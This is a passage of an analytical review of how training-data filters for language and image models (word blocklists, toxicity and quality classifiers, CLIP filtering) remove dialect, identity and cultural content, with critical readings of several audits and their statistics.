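Other developers have adopted similar rules. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, excluded every document that contained a word on its own list. The developers knew that some of these words were ambiguous, such as "zak", which can be an insult but usually means a bag or a pocket. The filter would therefore remove a Dutch recipe that called for a bag of flour. They planned to refine the list and add other measures.

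*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks whole websites, partly according to how many of their pages contain banned expressions. The blocklist is meant to catch as much harmful text as possible, and the paper says that it includes many harmless sites as a result. On a platform that hosts thousands of blogs under one address, such a rule could remove some blogs because of what others contain.

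*WebCode2M* (2024), a dataset of web page designs, uses a gentler version of the blocklist filter. It removes a page only if listed words occur more than 20 times, because ordinary pages often contain a few. That would keep most recipes and museum notes, though long pages are still more likely to exceed a fixed count. Limiting the share of listed words instead would avoid this.

It is unknown how common blocklists are among leading developers. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports. The reports for ten recent models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harmful content. Others described it in a sentence or two.

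### Toxicity classifiers and dialect

Many developers now use a toxicity classifier, which scores text by its resemblance to examples that people have labelled as toxic. In principle it can take account of context, but if the labellers found African American expressions rude, it will score those expressions as toxic wherever they occur.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters that judged language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American texts than to texts in the English associated with white Americans. However, the team chose texts that a dialect classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence, the range in which native speakers had confirmed the fewest of its labels.

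A second test is more convincing because it used texts from known sources: transcripts of recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The lyrics, the only artefacts in the comparison, usually came last. The scores are averages, so they do not show how many songs a given threshold would delete.

Toxicity classifiers flagged far fewer mentions of named people than the Shutterstock list did. Each of the three classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tried flagged less than 1% of mentions in every group. The classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful, so the choice of classifier affects which subjects disappear.

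### The 2026 audit and its denominators

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger audit of harm filters. The researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot and extracted sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. They ran four filters on them: the Shutterstock list, the Hatebase list of slurs, the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

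| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Central American mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 2026 paper computes the first row's rates for identity groups within 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are almost certainly not removal rates for ordinary text. This explains why they are higher than the rates found by Stranisci and Hardmeier, who had applied the same list to the same snapshot and caught at most 4.2% of mentions of named people.

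Such rates can mislead readers about which group loses more. Suppose two groups have 1,000 sentences each. The filters flag 10 from the first group, 8 of them through the blocklist, and 100 from the second, 50 of them through the blocklist. The blocklist's rate among flagged sentences is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, but it would remove 0.8% of all the first group's sentences and 5% of the second's.

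The published figures do not quite fit this description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. The transgender rates add up to 100.9%, but the cisgender rates add up to only 77.3%. Either some sentences that no filter flagged were included, or the thresholds changed between steps, so the denominator is unclear.

The difference between 76.8% and 48.5% is therefore weak evidence about how much text mentioning transgender people a builder would lose. The direction of the difference is plausible, given what Dodge and colleagues found for sexual orientations. In 2026 the list also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men (61.4% against 47.3%), and the 2025 study, which doesn't have the problem of preselected sentences, supports the direction of that difference. But the 2026 paper's claim that filters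 over-flag transgender people as a group rests only on the Shutterstock list, because the other three filters flagged transgender mentions no more often than cisgender ones.

The Central American result needs even more caution. Stranisci and colleagues do not report how many sentences it is based on or how many websites they came from. A nonzero rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences, and all the regions together had 9,975. The 99.3% rate is so high that the sentences seem most likely to come from a single source, such as an adult site that repeats one template or one performer's name. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they would not account for a shared source.

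HateBERT flagged only 0.4% of these passages, but it hardly flagged anything for any group, so its low rate doesn't show that they were harmless. The Dolma classifier's 8.1% is more informative because it is well below that classifier's usual rate. By contrast, three guardrails (models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot) flagged between 66% and 99% of the same passages. Sexual adverts without abusive language would fit this pattern. Until someone counts the sources, the figure should not count as evidence that filters erase Central American culture.

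### What the annotators would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. In one example, only the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

The students agreed on 85% of decisions, but they would have agreed often by chance because both usually chose to keep the sentence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

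κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa of 0.46 is moderate and implies a chance agreement of about 72%. More importantly, the researchers had picked extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. Such sentences are probably more often worth keeping than obvious pornography, so the share worth keeping among all flagged sentences is probably below 88.5%.

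The students were also fairly lenient. They kept some escort adverts because removing them would make sex workers less visible, a reason few dataset builders would accept. Dodge and colleagues read whole pages and found that only 22% to 36% of their sample was harmless. The two checks measured different things in different material. Together they suggest that the filters make many mistakes, but they don't show how many.

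### From mentions of people to artefacts

All these audits count people or dialects, and none gives a removal rate for any dish, garment or ritual. Counting people doesn't directly measure the loss of cultural artefacts, because a page can mention a Honduran singer without describing any Honduran music.

The blocklist also removes pages about artefacts, because it ignores what a page is about. How much a culture loses depends on how often its vocabulary includes listed words. A typical page about adalu contains none and would be kept, while any page that names spotted dick would be removed, however many people wrote about it. British cooking is hardly marginalised, so a group's lack of power does not fully explain what the blocklist removes. The blocklist seems most likely to harm artefacts that deal with sex, insult or the body, such as rap lyrics, bawdy songs, erotic temple carvings and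 fertility rites, and anything that LGBTQ+ people make about their own lives.

Two sentences flagged by automated systems in the 2026 audit support this. One describes how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The other discusses a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Both sentences record artworks, and the annotators would have kept them. But these are examples the researchers chose, so they cannot show how common such losses are.

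A direct test would be simple because both versions of C4 are public. Someone could take the names of a few thousand songs, dishes and festivals from a source other than Wikimedia, search for them in each version, and compare the counts by culture.

### Removing toxic text or labelling it

Developers have good reason to worry about toxic training text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found a considerable amount of it in the corpora of the time. It also found that steering a finished model reduced toxic output but didn't fully prevent it, so it recommended choosing training data carefully. Word lists also take little compute to apply. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* urges people to abandon the Shutterstock list as outdated, but it accepts that lists scale easily to trillions of tokens and proposes a better one.

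More recent evidence complicates the case for removal. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, varying the share of 4chan text in steps from zero to 25%. Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output, but they also formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress. The researchers identified the pattern of activity associated with toxic text and shifted the models away from it during text generation. After this correction, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone.

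Li and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and the models trained on more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. The experiment also provides little evidence about lyrics or dialect. It suggests that developers who correct a model after training may not need to delete every page with a rude word. Developers who release a model without such a correction still have a reason to filter.

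Dataset makers can label toxic text instead of removing it. Two methods that Li and colleagues used for comparison, MEDA and INST, add a toxicity label to the training text so that a model can learn the difference and be told to avoid toxic text. In their tests, both gave a worse balance between low toxicity and general ability than training on 4chan data and then steering the model.

Dataset builders can also publish labels with the text for other builders to use. The corpus in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) labels adult pages with the help of a blocklist that schools use to control internet access. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, does the same and leaves any deletion to its users, mainly because the blocklist includes some sites by mistake, which is a serious error in a language with few sites.

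A label can have the same bias as a filter. If a classifier scores African American lyrics as toxic and a developer writes that score into the training text, the lyrics stay in the data, but the model learns to avoid the dialect. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often each filter flags text about different groups, and consult members of those groups. The same checks would work for labels, and a developer who finds a biased label can correct it without collecting the pages again.

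## Classifiers that select high-quality English text

An English recipe for adalu on a Lagos blog would pass the C4 blocklist, but many later corpora also require a page to score well with a quality classifier. This step can remove far more text than the blocklist did. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a popular corpus of this kind, contains 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, so its classifier discarded more than 90% of the text that had passed FineWeb's other filters.

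### How a quality classifier works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure. Developers collect good examples, such as Wikipedia articles or books, and train a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. They then score the pages in the crawl and keep the top fraction. If the classifier were ideal and had trained on equal numbers of both kinds of text, its score for a text x would be

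s(x) = H(x) / (H(x) + C(x))

Here H(x) is the probability of the text among the good examples and C(x) is its probability in the crawl. A text that is four times as probable among the good examples scores 0.8, and one that is four times as probable in the crawl scores 0.2. A text that is equally rare in both scores 0.5, so rarity alone does not lower a score. A rare text scores low if it looks more like the rest of the web than like the good examples.

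FineWeb-Edu's developers used ratings instead of a collection of good examples. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, explains that a much smaller model learned from 450,000 of these ratings. The small model then scored the whole corpus, because using the large one would have been too expensive.

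FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3. A version with a cut-off of 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36% of FineWeb. The cut-off matters most for rare artefacts. If a dish appears on five pages, and each page passes independently at the average rate, the chance that at least one is kept is about 89% with a cut-off of 2 but only 36% with a cut-off of 3.

### Two texts about adalu

These two invented texts show how style can affect a score. The first resembles an encyclopedia entry:

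> Adalu is a Nigerian dish of beans and maize. Common ingredients include palm oil, onions and chilli pepper. The dish is popular in the southwest of the country.

The second is how somebody might explain the recipe aloud:

> My mother never measured anything. You boil your beans first, and when they are nearly soft you put the fresh corn. Don't stir too much or the beans will break.

A simple classifier gives every word or short phrase a weight and adds up the weights. Suppose that "is a", "include" and "popular in" each double the odds that a text is a good example, while "my", "you" and "don't" each halve them, counting each phrase once. If both texts start at even odds, the encyclopedia entry ends at 8 to 1, a score of 0.89, and the spoken recipe ends at 1 to 8, a score of 0.11.

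Only the spoken recipe explains when to add the corn and what can go wrong. The encyclopedia entry has different information, such as where people eat the dish, so a model would benefit from training on both. A language model that rates educational value could in principle score the spoken recipe highly for what it teaches, but style also affects its scores.

### The GPT-3 filter and US school newspapers

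The best-known early quality classifier helped to select training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its examples of good text were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They then compared the scores with census data for each school's area.

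Larger schools and schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in a school's average score. A school in an entirely rural county would score about seven points below a similar school in an entirely urban one. Together, the social factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

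An article's subject made a much larger difference to its score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and elections scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored about 25 points higher. The lowest-scoring topic, whose typical words included "Christmas", "dress" and "holiday", was about six points below food. Food, clothing and celebrations, three of the main kinds of cultural artefact, all scored near the bottom. Music scored 11 points above food.

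An article that used "I", "we" or "you" also scored about five points lower than a comparable one without these words, and doubling an article's length added about nine points.

These scores were a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even below amateur fan fiction. A classifier like this could easily give a low score to a praise poem or a transcript of a folk play.

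Articles by American teenagers can't show how OpenAI's filter treated writing from Nigeria or Peru. OpenAI also sampled pages according to their scores instead of applying a fixed cut-off, so some low-scoring pages would have been kept.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

Most web pages do not say who wrote them, but many websites have an "about me" or "about us" page. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million such sites from Common Crawl and used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and countries from these pages. They also took one other page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it: five quality models, one set of rules and four language detectors.

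To compare the classifiers, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. If a classifier treated all occupations alike, all its rates in this table would be 10%.

| Good examples used | Often removed | Often kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
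| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters 25%, crafters 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

Removing estate agents' pages does little harm to culture. Removing quilters' pages is more worrying, especially because the classifier based on Wikipedia alone often kept pages by sopranos, conductors and composers. These classifiers therefore seem to reproduce the old distinction between fine art and craft that also shaped museum collections.

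However, part of the difference may be due to how little prose some pages contain, rather than to prestige. Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered topics, such as fashion and online shops, and found mostly product names and specifications. The original pages may have relied on pictures. A quilter's site, for example, can be a rich cultural record but have very little text for a language model to learn from.

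The filters removed pages from Asian websites at the highest rates. One language detector, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. The rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains some of the difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about industrial equipment. But the language detectors still gave Asian websites the lowest scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

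They found two reasons why detectors rejected English pages from countries where English is not the main language. The detectors sometimes misclassified English as another language when it contained many local names of people, places or products. Other pages were in two languages, and a detector that gives the whole page one score lowers that score for every paragraph that isn't English. A Chennai temple's website that prints each prayer in Tamil and explains it in English would be at risk for both reasons, and an English corpus could lose the useful English explanations along with the Tamil.

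The study probably understates this problem, because it included only pages that one detector had already scored as more likely than not to be English. It also ran each filter separately, while corpus builders apply several in a row. The scores had no significant relationship with a country's GDP.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is sensitive to style, though perhaps less so than the GPT-3 filter, because it learned from ratings of educational value. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information, then scored both versions with the classifier. The mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average rose in all 26 subject areas.

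Most rewritten pages still scored well below 3, but about 6% of pages crossed that threshold after rewriting, according to the paper's results (7% according to its abstract). This is a large share because few pages pass in their original form. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 8.3% of FineWeb's text from before 2022 scored at least 3, and 9.7% of its text since then.

The experiment does not completely separate style from content. A language model that rewrites a messy page will probably remove leftover menus and put the facts in a clearer order, which could make the page more educational. Rewriting the same pages in another tidy style, such as a friendly letter, would have helped show how much of the rise was due to Wikipedia's style in particular.

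Some of the error comes from the ratings that the classifier learned to imitate. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the same instructions as the large language model, and their ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores changed most when the text was rewritten, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

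### African American Language in open corpora

Deas and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on eleven corpora in addition to C4 (see the previous section). The table shows the share of documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language in seven of the twelve corpora. The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline are estimates from samples.

| Corpus | Documents labelled as African American Language |
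|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu's share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, but this doesn't establish severe exclusion amplification, because the table can't show how much real writing in the dialect the filter discarded. Many texts with this label are not really in the dialect, as the C4 sample showed, and some are lists of search terms, which an educational filter ought to remove.

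Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested gave lower scores to African American texts. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia. Perhaps the labelled texts contained many musicians' names, which are also common on Wikipedia.

The team also notes that the tests developers use to choose their filters contain little of the dialect, since they come from sources such as academic exams and video captions. A developer could filter out nearly all of the dialect and see no change in the test results.

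### Scoring pages for cultural specificity

Most classifiers affect cultural content without measuring it. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, introduced a direct measure by having a language model rate 14 million web pages on how closely their content was tied to a particular place or culture. The scale runs from "highly localized", which includes local restaurant reviews and descriptions of festivals, to "completely universal", which includes mathematics.

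The team then trained models on only the universal pages from Amazon's second-best tier of web data. These models did better at mathematics and coding than models trained on the whole tier, but slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Varshney and colleagues attribute the lower MMLU scores to lost breadth, because the filter had removed material on law, social science and regional history.

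Their explanation is plausible, but the decline was marginal and they did not check which MMLU questions caused it. MMLU has no questions like how to cook adalu. If removing local pages lowers scores even on this test, the loss of knowledge about festivals and food is probably larger, but nobody measured it.

The filter that the team finally recommends keeps the roughly 10% of pages that are educational, require some reasoning and will not go out of date, regardless of their cultural specificity. A recipe should meet the condition of not going out of date, since the researchers count how-to guides as evergreen, but it could easily fail the other two.

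The same score could help keep local material. The researchers suggest using it in other languages to find knowledge that English sources lack. This would work for English too, for example with a lower educational threshold for pages about local customs.

### The case for strict filtering

The main defence of strict filters is that they save a great deal of computing. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, another filtered corpus, can match a baseline with as little as a tenth of the tokens. The researchers adapted FineWeb-Edu's classifier to other languages and kept the top 10% of pages. Trained on the same number of tokens, a one-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% across nine benchmarks with the filter and 38.5% without it.

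The improvement was uneven. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the filtered model scored 49.0% compared with 38.8%. On the English version of HellaSwag, which asks how everyday situations continue, it scored 54.7% compared with 54.3%. Text that a classifier chose for its educational value evidently helps most with school questions.

Filtering can help even when good text is scarce. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained German models repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set or once on a larger, more loosely filtered one. The small set consistently gave better results. A developer with a limited budget therefore has a reason to filter strictly, and a better general model may also be more useful to people from marginalised groups.

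Some of the benefit of a quality classifier may be available without judging each page. A classifier chooses between pages on the same subject, but it also changes the mix of subjects and formats in a corpus. *Organize the Web* (2025) copied only that mix and picked pages at random within each combination of subject and format. This recovered 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but it worked less well for DCLM's.

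As a compromise, a developer could decide openly how much text about food to include, then sample that text without penalising a conversational style. The copied mix might still contain too little text about food, but the developer could see the amount and change it.

### Removing noise

Nait Saada and colleagues questioned the usual explanation for these gains, that a classifier finds text resembling the good examples. As they made their filters stricter, small models generally answered more science questions correctly. But with most sets of good examples, the models eventually became worse at predicting those examples.

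This happens because the scoring formula rewards text for being unlike the crawl as well as for being like the good examples, so a strict filter mainly selects text for being unlike most of the web. The paper's title describes this as removing noise.

Calling the text that these classifiers remove "noise" makes the filtering sound more neutral than it is. In a further test, Nait Saada and colleagues reasoned that if one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should do better even on messy text. This held when they deliberately corrupted text, but not when a quality classifier sorted text into tiers. They concluded that the classifier's scores were closer to a measure of style or subject than of cleanliness. A filter based on such scores can therefore remove a grandmother's spoken recipe along with a great deal of junk.

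### When models do better without filters

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (May 2026) reported in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter training data at all. They made five filtered versions of a Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the data many times.

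Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, even though the researchers judged them partly by how well they predicted text from FineWeb-Edu.

Larger models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about France still contains "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are connected. By the same logic, a badly formatted page that mentions adalu, beans and maize could still be useful, particularly if few other pages mention the dish.

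These results depend on a large model and enough computing power to train it for a long time, and the requirements grow quickly with the amount of data. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the unfiltered 670-million-token sample before it did better than it did with a standard filter, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would become better than filtering it at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

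This finding is consistent with the German one, because the German models made only one pass through the more loosely filtered data, with much less computing power than unfiltered text needs to outperform filtered text. Developers without the computing power to train on everything will still benefit from filtering, at least on the usual benchmarks. Those with more should be able to loosen their filters gradually, long before they can drop them entirely.

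It is also uncertain how well the result applies to newer data, because the sample came from before 2023 and probably contained little of the AI-generated text common in recent crawls. Mohri and colleagues left out post-training and the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Developers may be slow to notice when a looser filter becomes worthwhile. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often choose their data by testing small models. If small models benefit more from filtering, developers who rely on these tests will tend to choose a stricter filter than a large model needs.

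### Tests of cultural knowledge

Neither the Amazon study nor *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tested cultural knowledge, but Sabolčec and colleagues did in October 2026 and found no sign of harm. They used INCLUDE, a set of questions from local exams in many languages, and the easier version of CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries.

INCLUDE is the fairer comparison because some models were trained from the start on either filtered or unfiltered data. The one-billion-parameter models scored 29.1% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter and 28.2% without a quality classifier. But most of the questions have four options, so both models did little better than guessing. The questions also come from exams, which educational text should help with.

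On CulturalBench, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 57.6% to 61.6% after a final stage of training on filtered text. The improvement may come from the extra training rather than the filter, because the researchers report no CulturalBench score for a model that had the same final stage with unfiltered text. The model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the filtered text made up less than 1% of its total training, so it had probably learned most of its information about food and festivals before the filter had any effect.

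The scores for single countries are too noisy to be conclusive. After the final stage, the model's score for France fell from 64.3% to 57.1%. Those percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 14, so the decline could come from a single question.

A version of the classifier trained only on English pages led to a lower CulturalBench score, 59.3%. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting a classifier to other languages adds no cultural bias if the original English classifier has none. They did not test whether the English classifier is biased. That test would require training two models from scratch, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, both large enough to answer questions about customs. It would also need enough questions per country to detect a loss.

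## CLIP filtering of image and text pairs in LAION and DataComp

An image model learns what adalu looks like from photographs that come with the word "adalu". On the web, this text is usually alt text, the description in a page's code that screen readers use for blind visitors. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of homepage images had no alt text. Of the images that did have alt text, 10.9% had uninformative text, such as the word "blank". Site owners also write alt text to attract search engines, whether or not it describes the picture.

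Developers therefore look for pairs in which the text matches the image, often with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it to build sets of up to five billion pairs from Common Crawl. DataComp, a competition in which teams try to select the best training data from a shared pool, also used CLIP. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's data.

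### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP has one part that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained the two parts together on 400 million images with English text, so that the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions. OpenAI has never released this training data.

The filter calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

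cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results, and |x| and |y| are their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The filter drops every image and text pair that scores below a threshold.

LAION set the threshold at 0.3 for its first large dataset and at 0.28 for the English part of its second. DataComp's filter keeps the highest-scoring 30% of CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.243 with one version of CLIP and 0.281 with another, so interpreting a score requires knowing which version produced it.

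### A correct caption that fails

Suppose CLIP's vectors had only three numbers: one for beans and maize, one for bowls, and one for whatever distinguishes written captions from pictures. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.) A photograph of a bowl of adalu has the vector (4, 3, 0). The table shows how three text vectors would score against it.

| Caption | Text vector | Score |
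|---|---|---|
| "a bowl of food" | (1, 1, 4) | 0.33 |
| "adalu", if CLIP never learned the word | (0, 1, 4) | 0.15 |
| "adalu", if CLIP did learn it | (2, 0, 4) | 0.36 |

With a threshold of 0.28, the vague caption passes and the correct one fails, although the correct one would have scored highest if CLIP had learned the word. A longer caption such as "adalu, a Nigerian dish of beans and corn" would probably pass because it also contains words CLIP has learned. The risk of losing a correct caption is greatest when it is little more than a local name or is written in Yoruba.

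The loss can then pass from one model to the next. A new model trained on the filtered data gets few or no pairs with the word "adalu", so it doesn't learn the word either. Researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on LAION's data, and anyone who used one of these as a filter could remove the same pairs again. The photograph may survive on another website with the caption "a bowl of food", but the new model then learns only that the picture shows food.

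### The audit of DataComp

To see what CLIP removes, Hong and colleagues ran the filter on a small version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. CommonPool doesn't record who or what a pair is about, so they inferred it. They detected the language of captions and searched them for the same identity words that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. They used software to guess the age, gender and race of people in the images. They worked out the country and type of each website from its web address.

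The table gives some of the retention rates. The rate for other languages is calculated from the paper's figures, not reported in the paper, and assumes that the sample of captions passed at the overall rate.

| Inferred group | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Captions in English | 48% |
| Captions in other languages | about 20% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Faces labelled male | 28% |
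| Faces labelled female | 25% |

English captions made up 35.5% of the sample before filtering and, at these retention rates, would make up about 57% after it. Among the other languages, rarer ones generally had lower retention rates, and Spanish, Dutch and French had some of the highest. This is exclusion amplification on a large scale, as one would expect from a model trained on English text.

Among country-code domains with at least 10,000 pairs, most of those with the lowest retention rates belonged to non-Western countries. The filter also kept a much larger share of pairs from American and British news sites than from news sites elsewhere. But when Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with English captions only, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and some non-Western countries had high rates. So language explains a good part of the regional gap, and an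 English caption on a Lagos blog is probably much less likely to be removed than a Yoruba one.

CLIP filtering kept a smaller share of captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" than of captions with other identity words. Some of those other words passed at about twice the overall rate, so the comparison doesn't show that the captions with lower rates did worse than the average pair. C4's blocklist had a similar effect, but it contained sexual terms, whereas CLIP wasn't trained to detect offensive text.

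Images with a face labelled male outnumbered those with a face labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. White faces made up about two thirds of the sample, but the filter kept them at a lower rate than Latino or Black faces. It kept Asian faces at the lowest rate. The audit therefore supports exclusion amplification for language and gender, but for race only in the case of Asian faces.

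Stock photograph sites had the highest retention rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next type. This makes sense because these sites need literal captions that customers can search for. A family's photograph of a naming ceremony is more likely to be captioned with the baby's name.

### How reliable the inferred labels are

The keyword labels were sometimes wrong. When the researchers read captions containing "black" and "white", they found that most were about clothes, so they dropped both words from the analysis. Language was also hard to detect because the captions were very short. The detector labelled at least 1% of captions as Catalan, more than Catalan's small share of the web would suggest, so some of these were probably in other languages. Such errors are too small to explain the gap between English and all other languages, but the rates for individual small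 languages are much less certain.

The researchers used two methods to label gender in the same 11,000 images, each with a single face. One was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial tool. The other compared each face's CLIP vector with those of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race for a research database. The second method labelled only the 5,514 images for which all the nearest matches had the same gender, and it agreed with Rekognition on 95.4% of them. This agreement suggests that the labels are reliable, but it is weaker evidence for the gap in retention rates, because both methods used the same images and Rekognition had picked out the faces for both.

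The race labels need more caution. In a test on standardised portraits from the research database, the method labelled 90.6% of faces correctly, but only 65% of Latina women's faces. Web photographs are more varied than these portraits. The labels also came from CLIP, the model under audit. Hong and colleagues say the labels show how CLIP associates a face with racial groups and do not predict anyone's race.

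Even with perfect labels, we would not know why the filter keeps more from one group than another. CLIP could be bad at recognising a group's images, or websites in some countries could have worse alt text, which any sensible filter would remove. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the causes to future work. They also examined only the CLIP step, but DataComp used other filters as well to make the dataset it finally released.

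### Tests with photographs from around the world

Counts show what a filter removes, but not whether a model misses it. To find out, researchers train models on different data and test them on photographs from many countries. The main tests are these:

- Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries, with each household's income.
- GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions.
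- A subset of Google Landmarks has 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries.
- MaRVL has pictures of concepts that native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose.

Usually the model has to pick the object's name from a list. In another version, called geo-localisation, researchers use only a few examples per country to train a simple classifier on the model's image vectors to predict which country a photograph comes from.

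None of these is specifically a test of dishes or rituals. Dollar Street comes closest to daily life, but the usual version leaves out objects that have no category in ImageNet, a standard image dataset whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries. It tests, for example, whether a model recognises a stove in Burundi as a stove. Geo-localisation is even less direct, since a model could guess the country from a plug socket or a street sign.

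### English-only and global training data

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained models of the same design as CLIP on three versions of a Google dataset: only the pairs with English text, pairs in all languages, and those same multilingual pairs with the text translated into English. They trained three models on each version, and all the models processed the same number of pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

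| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

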